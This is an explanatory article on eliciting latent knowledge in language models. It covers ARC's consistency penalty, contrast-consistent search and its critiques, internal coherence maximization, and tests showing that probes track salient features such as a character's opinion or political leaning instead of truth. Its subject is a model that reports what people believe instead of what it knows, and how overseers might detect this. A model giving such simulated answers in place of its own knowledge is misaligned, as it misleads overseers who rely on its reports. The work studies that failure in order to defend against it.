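Christiano and colleagues tentatively define a reason as a way of verifying that a reporter is probably consistent. The crudest reason, which they call "just because", is to run everything on many inputs and see that the answers fit. Often there will be a much shorter one. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. If one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes and another represents it at 11, a strong connection between them would explain most of this regularity without anyone having to run the whole model.

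Training could then search for a reporter together with an explanation of why its answers are consistent, and penalize some explanations more than others. It might favor short explanations, because the direct translator's consistency should follow from a few local facts about the predictor. Explaining the human simulator's consistency requires showing how the predictor produces patterns in the videos, and then how those patterns lead to consistent answers. Training might instead favor explanations based on the predictor over those based on the reporter, though ARC did not know how to define that distinction.

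ARC also considered treating honesty as a hypothesis, H: the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same reality, and the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. By Bayes' rule, finding a particular reason for consistency multiplies the odds of H by

P(reason | H) / P(reason | a random reporter)

If H started with odds of one to a million, this ratio would have to exceed a million before H became more likely than not. Consistency that follows from the predictor's own structure could be evidence that strong. But if the answers are consistent because the reporter searches for consistent stories, the ratio is low, since such a search would produce consistent answers whether or not they were true.

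Christiano and colleagues admitted that all of this was vague, and they had no good answer to what a reason is. After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, the default assumption that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. The paper described formalizing this assumption as an open problem that was then central to ARC's approach to ELK.

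## Consistency as a test for truth in language models

ARC described its penalty for an imaginary predictor. A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used a simpler kind of consistency to look for truth inside real language models. It introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, without labeled answers. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a model to share this property.

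### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS goes through these steps:

1. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes one statement that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". The two statements form a contrast pair.
2. It runs both statements through the language model and records the activations at the end of each.
3. It normalizes the activations by subtracting the average of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and likewise for "no". Otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the final word.
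4. It trains a probe to convert each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true.
5. To answer a question, it averages the probability of the "yes" statement with one minus the probability of the "no" statement.

The probe is very simple:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of normalized activations for statement x, θ holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

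consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 50% every time, so the confidence loss pushes one of the probabilities toward 0. The confidence loss isn't enough on its own, because a probe could reduce it to zero by assigning both statements a probability of 0.

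Neither loss determines whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and reported the more accurate one. This step uses labels, and it means the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. They also outlined a way to choose the reading without labels.

CCS and ARC's inconsistency penalty both use consistency to look for truth, but they check different things. CCS uses a fixed formula and no labels, whereas Christiano and colleagues relied on a person's judgment and labeled answers. CCS checks only negation, one pair at a time, so answers to different questions don't have to be consistent with each other. It also limits the classifier to a weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed, while ARC's reporter could be large enough to simulate a person.

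Burns and colleagues also set a different standard of success. They cited ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and treated their own version as an empirical problem on which researchers can make progress with current models.

### What CCS achieved

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, choosing the more sensible ending to a story and answering questions about a passage. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

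| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, calibrated so that each answer comes up half the time | 67.2% | 6.1 points |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 points |
| Top principal component | 70.1% | 4.1 points |
| Supervised probe, trained on correct labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points |

On average, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the supervised probe. The effect varied a lot between models. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. Probes also transferred between tasks. Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on other datasets, which suggests that CCS had found something that is not specific to one dataset.

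The third row of the table casts some doubt on the idea that consistency explains these results. The method in that row uses the same contrast pairs as CCS but has no consistency loss. It finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and it scored within about one point of CCS.

The test most relevant to ELK used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would also answer wrongly even if its activations still contained the right answer. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy under prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

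This evidence is encouraging but limited. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than from imitating the mistakes. CCS's accuracy also depended on where the probe read the activations. It held up in the encoder, which processes the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the decoder, which produces the output.

### Why the loss cannot identify truth

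Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Their first theorem applies to any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each question, however arbitrary. A probe that gives probability 1 to the statement matching the rule and 0 to the other has a loss of zero, the lowest possible.

The true answer to "Do people use only 10% of their brains?" is "no", but suppose that most people answer "yes". The table shows what the loss would be for five probes.

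| Probe | p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both statements | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Rejects both statements | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports the truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports what people believe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss rules out probes that give contradictory or uncertain answers, but people who hold a false belief usually also reject its negation. A probe that tracks their beliefs therefore does as well as one that tracks the truth, much as a human simulator does as well as a direct translator on ARC's training questions. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets of yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions, and every set can have zero loss.

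A second theorem covers real probes, whose probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1. It uses a slightly corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. For any question, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1. Doing this for selected questions can turn any probe into another with the same loss and any desired set of answers.

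The theorems do not establish which of these probes training will find. They show that the probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express all of them. Which one training finds depends on what the model represents, how prominently it represents it, the prompt, and the training procedure. Training might still favor a probe that tracks truth, but the loss gives no reason to expect that.

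### Experiments with competing features

Farquhar and colleagues then added features that could compete with the right answer. They mainly used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and in each experiment they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points.

In one experiment, a language model was given film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the activations did contain the information about them.

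Both statements in a contrast pair end with the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and fail the consistency check. To have a low loss, the probe has to combine the word with the answer. For example, it can classify "positive" as true when the added word is "Banana" and "negative" as true when it is "Shed". It then classifies exactly one statement in every pair as true.

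Nobody would add these words to a real dataset, so another experiment used a person's opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's stated opinion but not the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla, but a model with additional training to follow instructions needed several repetitions to show a similarly clear effect.

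Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. That would be a simpler explanation than the apparent one, that the probe finds someone's belief instead of the truth.

A third experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the final question. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and half the texts were about companies. In the examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while still doing well on other topics. The other two unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer, so this evidence is more mixed.

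Farquhar and colleagues also tried a case closer to ordinary human error, using propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. In a post about their work, they report that the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, so they couldn't show that CCS had found those beliefs. They still thought CCS probably finds the beliefs of others; most of them were 90–95% confident and one was 75% confident. Their experiments show that CCS can follow a prominent feature other than truth, but they are much weaker evidence about how often it would follow human misconceptions.

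### How many features look like truth?

In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben (2022) calls a feature "truth-like" if it gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns responds to the problem by arguing that a model will have only a few such features, so researchers could find them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge.

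Further constraints might help distinguish a probe for human belief from a probe for the model's knowledge. For example, on questions that no person can answer, a probe for human belief should stay near 50%, while a probe for the model's knowledge could be confident.

Farquhar and colleagues instead expect many candidates. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. More capable models might also represent the beliefs of imagined AI systems. Those systems could be confident about questions no person can answer, so the extra constraint would not exclude their beliefs.

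If a model represents truth along a single direction in its activations, reading it off is far simpler than the cheating procedures ARC described, and allowing only simple probes could achieve much of what ARC wanted from a penalty. This restriction would also help a probe trained on labels, so it isn't a special advantage of consistency. It excludes only probes that would have to simulate a person themselves, so a simple probe can still read what people believe if the model already represents it.

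In their post, Farquhar and colleagues gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS is unlikely to help directly in implementing alignment strategies. They were less sure about unsupervised consistency methods in general, but gave a 70% probability that those would not help directly either. They would become more hopeful if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the beliefs it simulates, found a loss whose structure gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge, or developed an objective way to check whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found.

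### Asking the model which labels belong together

Burns was later one of the researchers behind a method that compares answers across questions, as ARC's penalty does. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels. The search tries to maximize

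score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To calculate mutual predictability, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labeled examples, and takes the log probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It then adds up these log probabilities. The weight α usually starts at 50.

The search begins with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes keeps it when the score falls, though it does this less often as the search goes on.

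Logical consistency plays a small part in this. The only rules are that two different answers to a question can't both be true, and that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rules allow four sets of labels, so picking the one that rates both honesty and correct code as more harmless depends on the model's existing concept of "harmless".

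The rules are mainly meant to stop the search from giving every example the same label, which would be easy to predict but useless. Without them, results were only moderately worse on questions about common misconceptions, but the search almost always collapsed when the task was to choose the better of two replies. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the more important part of the score, and suggest that it also enforces probabilistic kinds of consistency that are hard to write as rules.

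ICM was much more accurate than CCS on all three of the main tasks:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Identifying common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last column are correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdsourced human judgments for the third. The comparison with CCS doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because ICM also trains the language model, while CCS trains only a probe.

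The result on misconceptions is the most relevant to the human simulator. "What many people wrongly believe" is also a coherent idea, so ICM could have found labels that fit it, but it mostly found the correct answers. However, people have already identified these misconceptions, so a well-informed person would also give the correct answers.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task somewhat beyond human ability, telling which of two blog posts was written by a man. People were right about 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, nearly the same as training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average it matched an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

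ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in how the model understands the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, they add that the method can't handle long inputs because it has to show the model many examples at once. They used a modified version for the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. People still have to specify the task and check that the model has understood it as they intended.

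*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work, treating ICM, debate and related techniques as ways to make a model's behavior more coherent. In this account, coherence is a regularizer, like ARC's penalty, and favors sets of answers that have a short description under the pretrained model. It carries a similar risk, since a false set of answers may have a short description if many people give those answers in the model's training data.

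### When another feature is more prominent than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods on datasets with other features that the methods could pick up instead of truth. It did not test ICM, but it did test bootstrapped prompting, a related method that needs less compute, in which a model labels some examples and then uses those labels as a guide for labeling others. Canavan and colleagues report that *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) found bootstrapped prompting's labels to be about as accurate as ICM's.

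In one test, models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, and the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results fit the idea that the methods follow whatever is most salient to the model, because another person's opinion is probably more salient than grammar.

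A dataset of political statements gave a more natural version of the problem. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method mostly gave the right labels. When it asked whether the statements were correct, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than the facts, and the only exceptions combined many probes.

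Tampering with the SmartVault should be rare, which raises a further difficulty. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar imbalance on sequences of computer commands, using training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. They measured the chance that a method would rate a randomly chosen safe sequence as safer than a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on easy, labeled statements scored 0.87 with a large model and 0.67 with a smaller one. No other method scored above 0.75 with either model.

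Canavan and colleagues also tried adding the CCS loss on hard, unlabeled questions to an ordinary loss on easy, labeled ones. The combined loss has the same form as ARC's proposal but uses a much weaker consistency check. Combining the two losses sometimes helped, as did combining many probes, but neither was reliable across the tests.

They found these failures only because they had the correct answers. Someone using the same methods to detect wrongdoing that people can't recognize wouldn't have those answers, and might not notice that a probe was tracking something other than truth.
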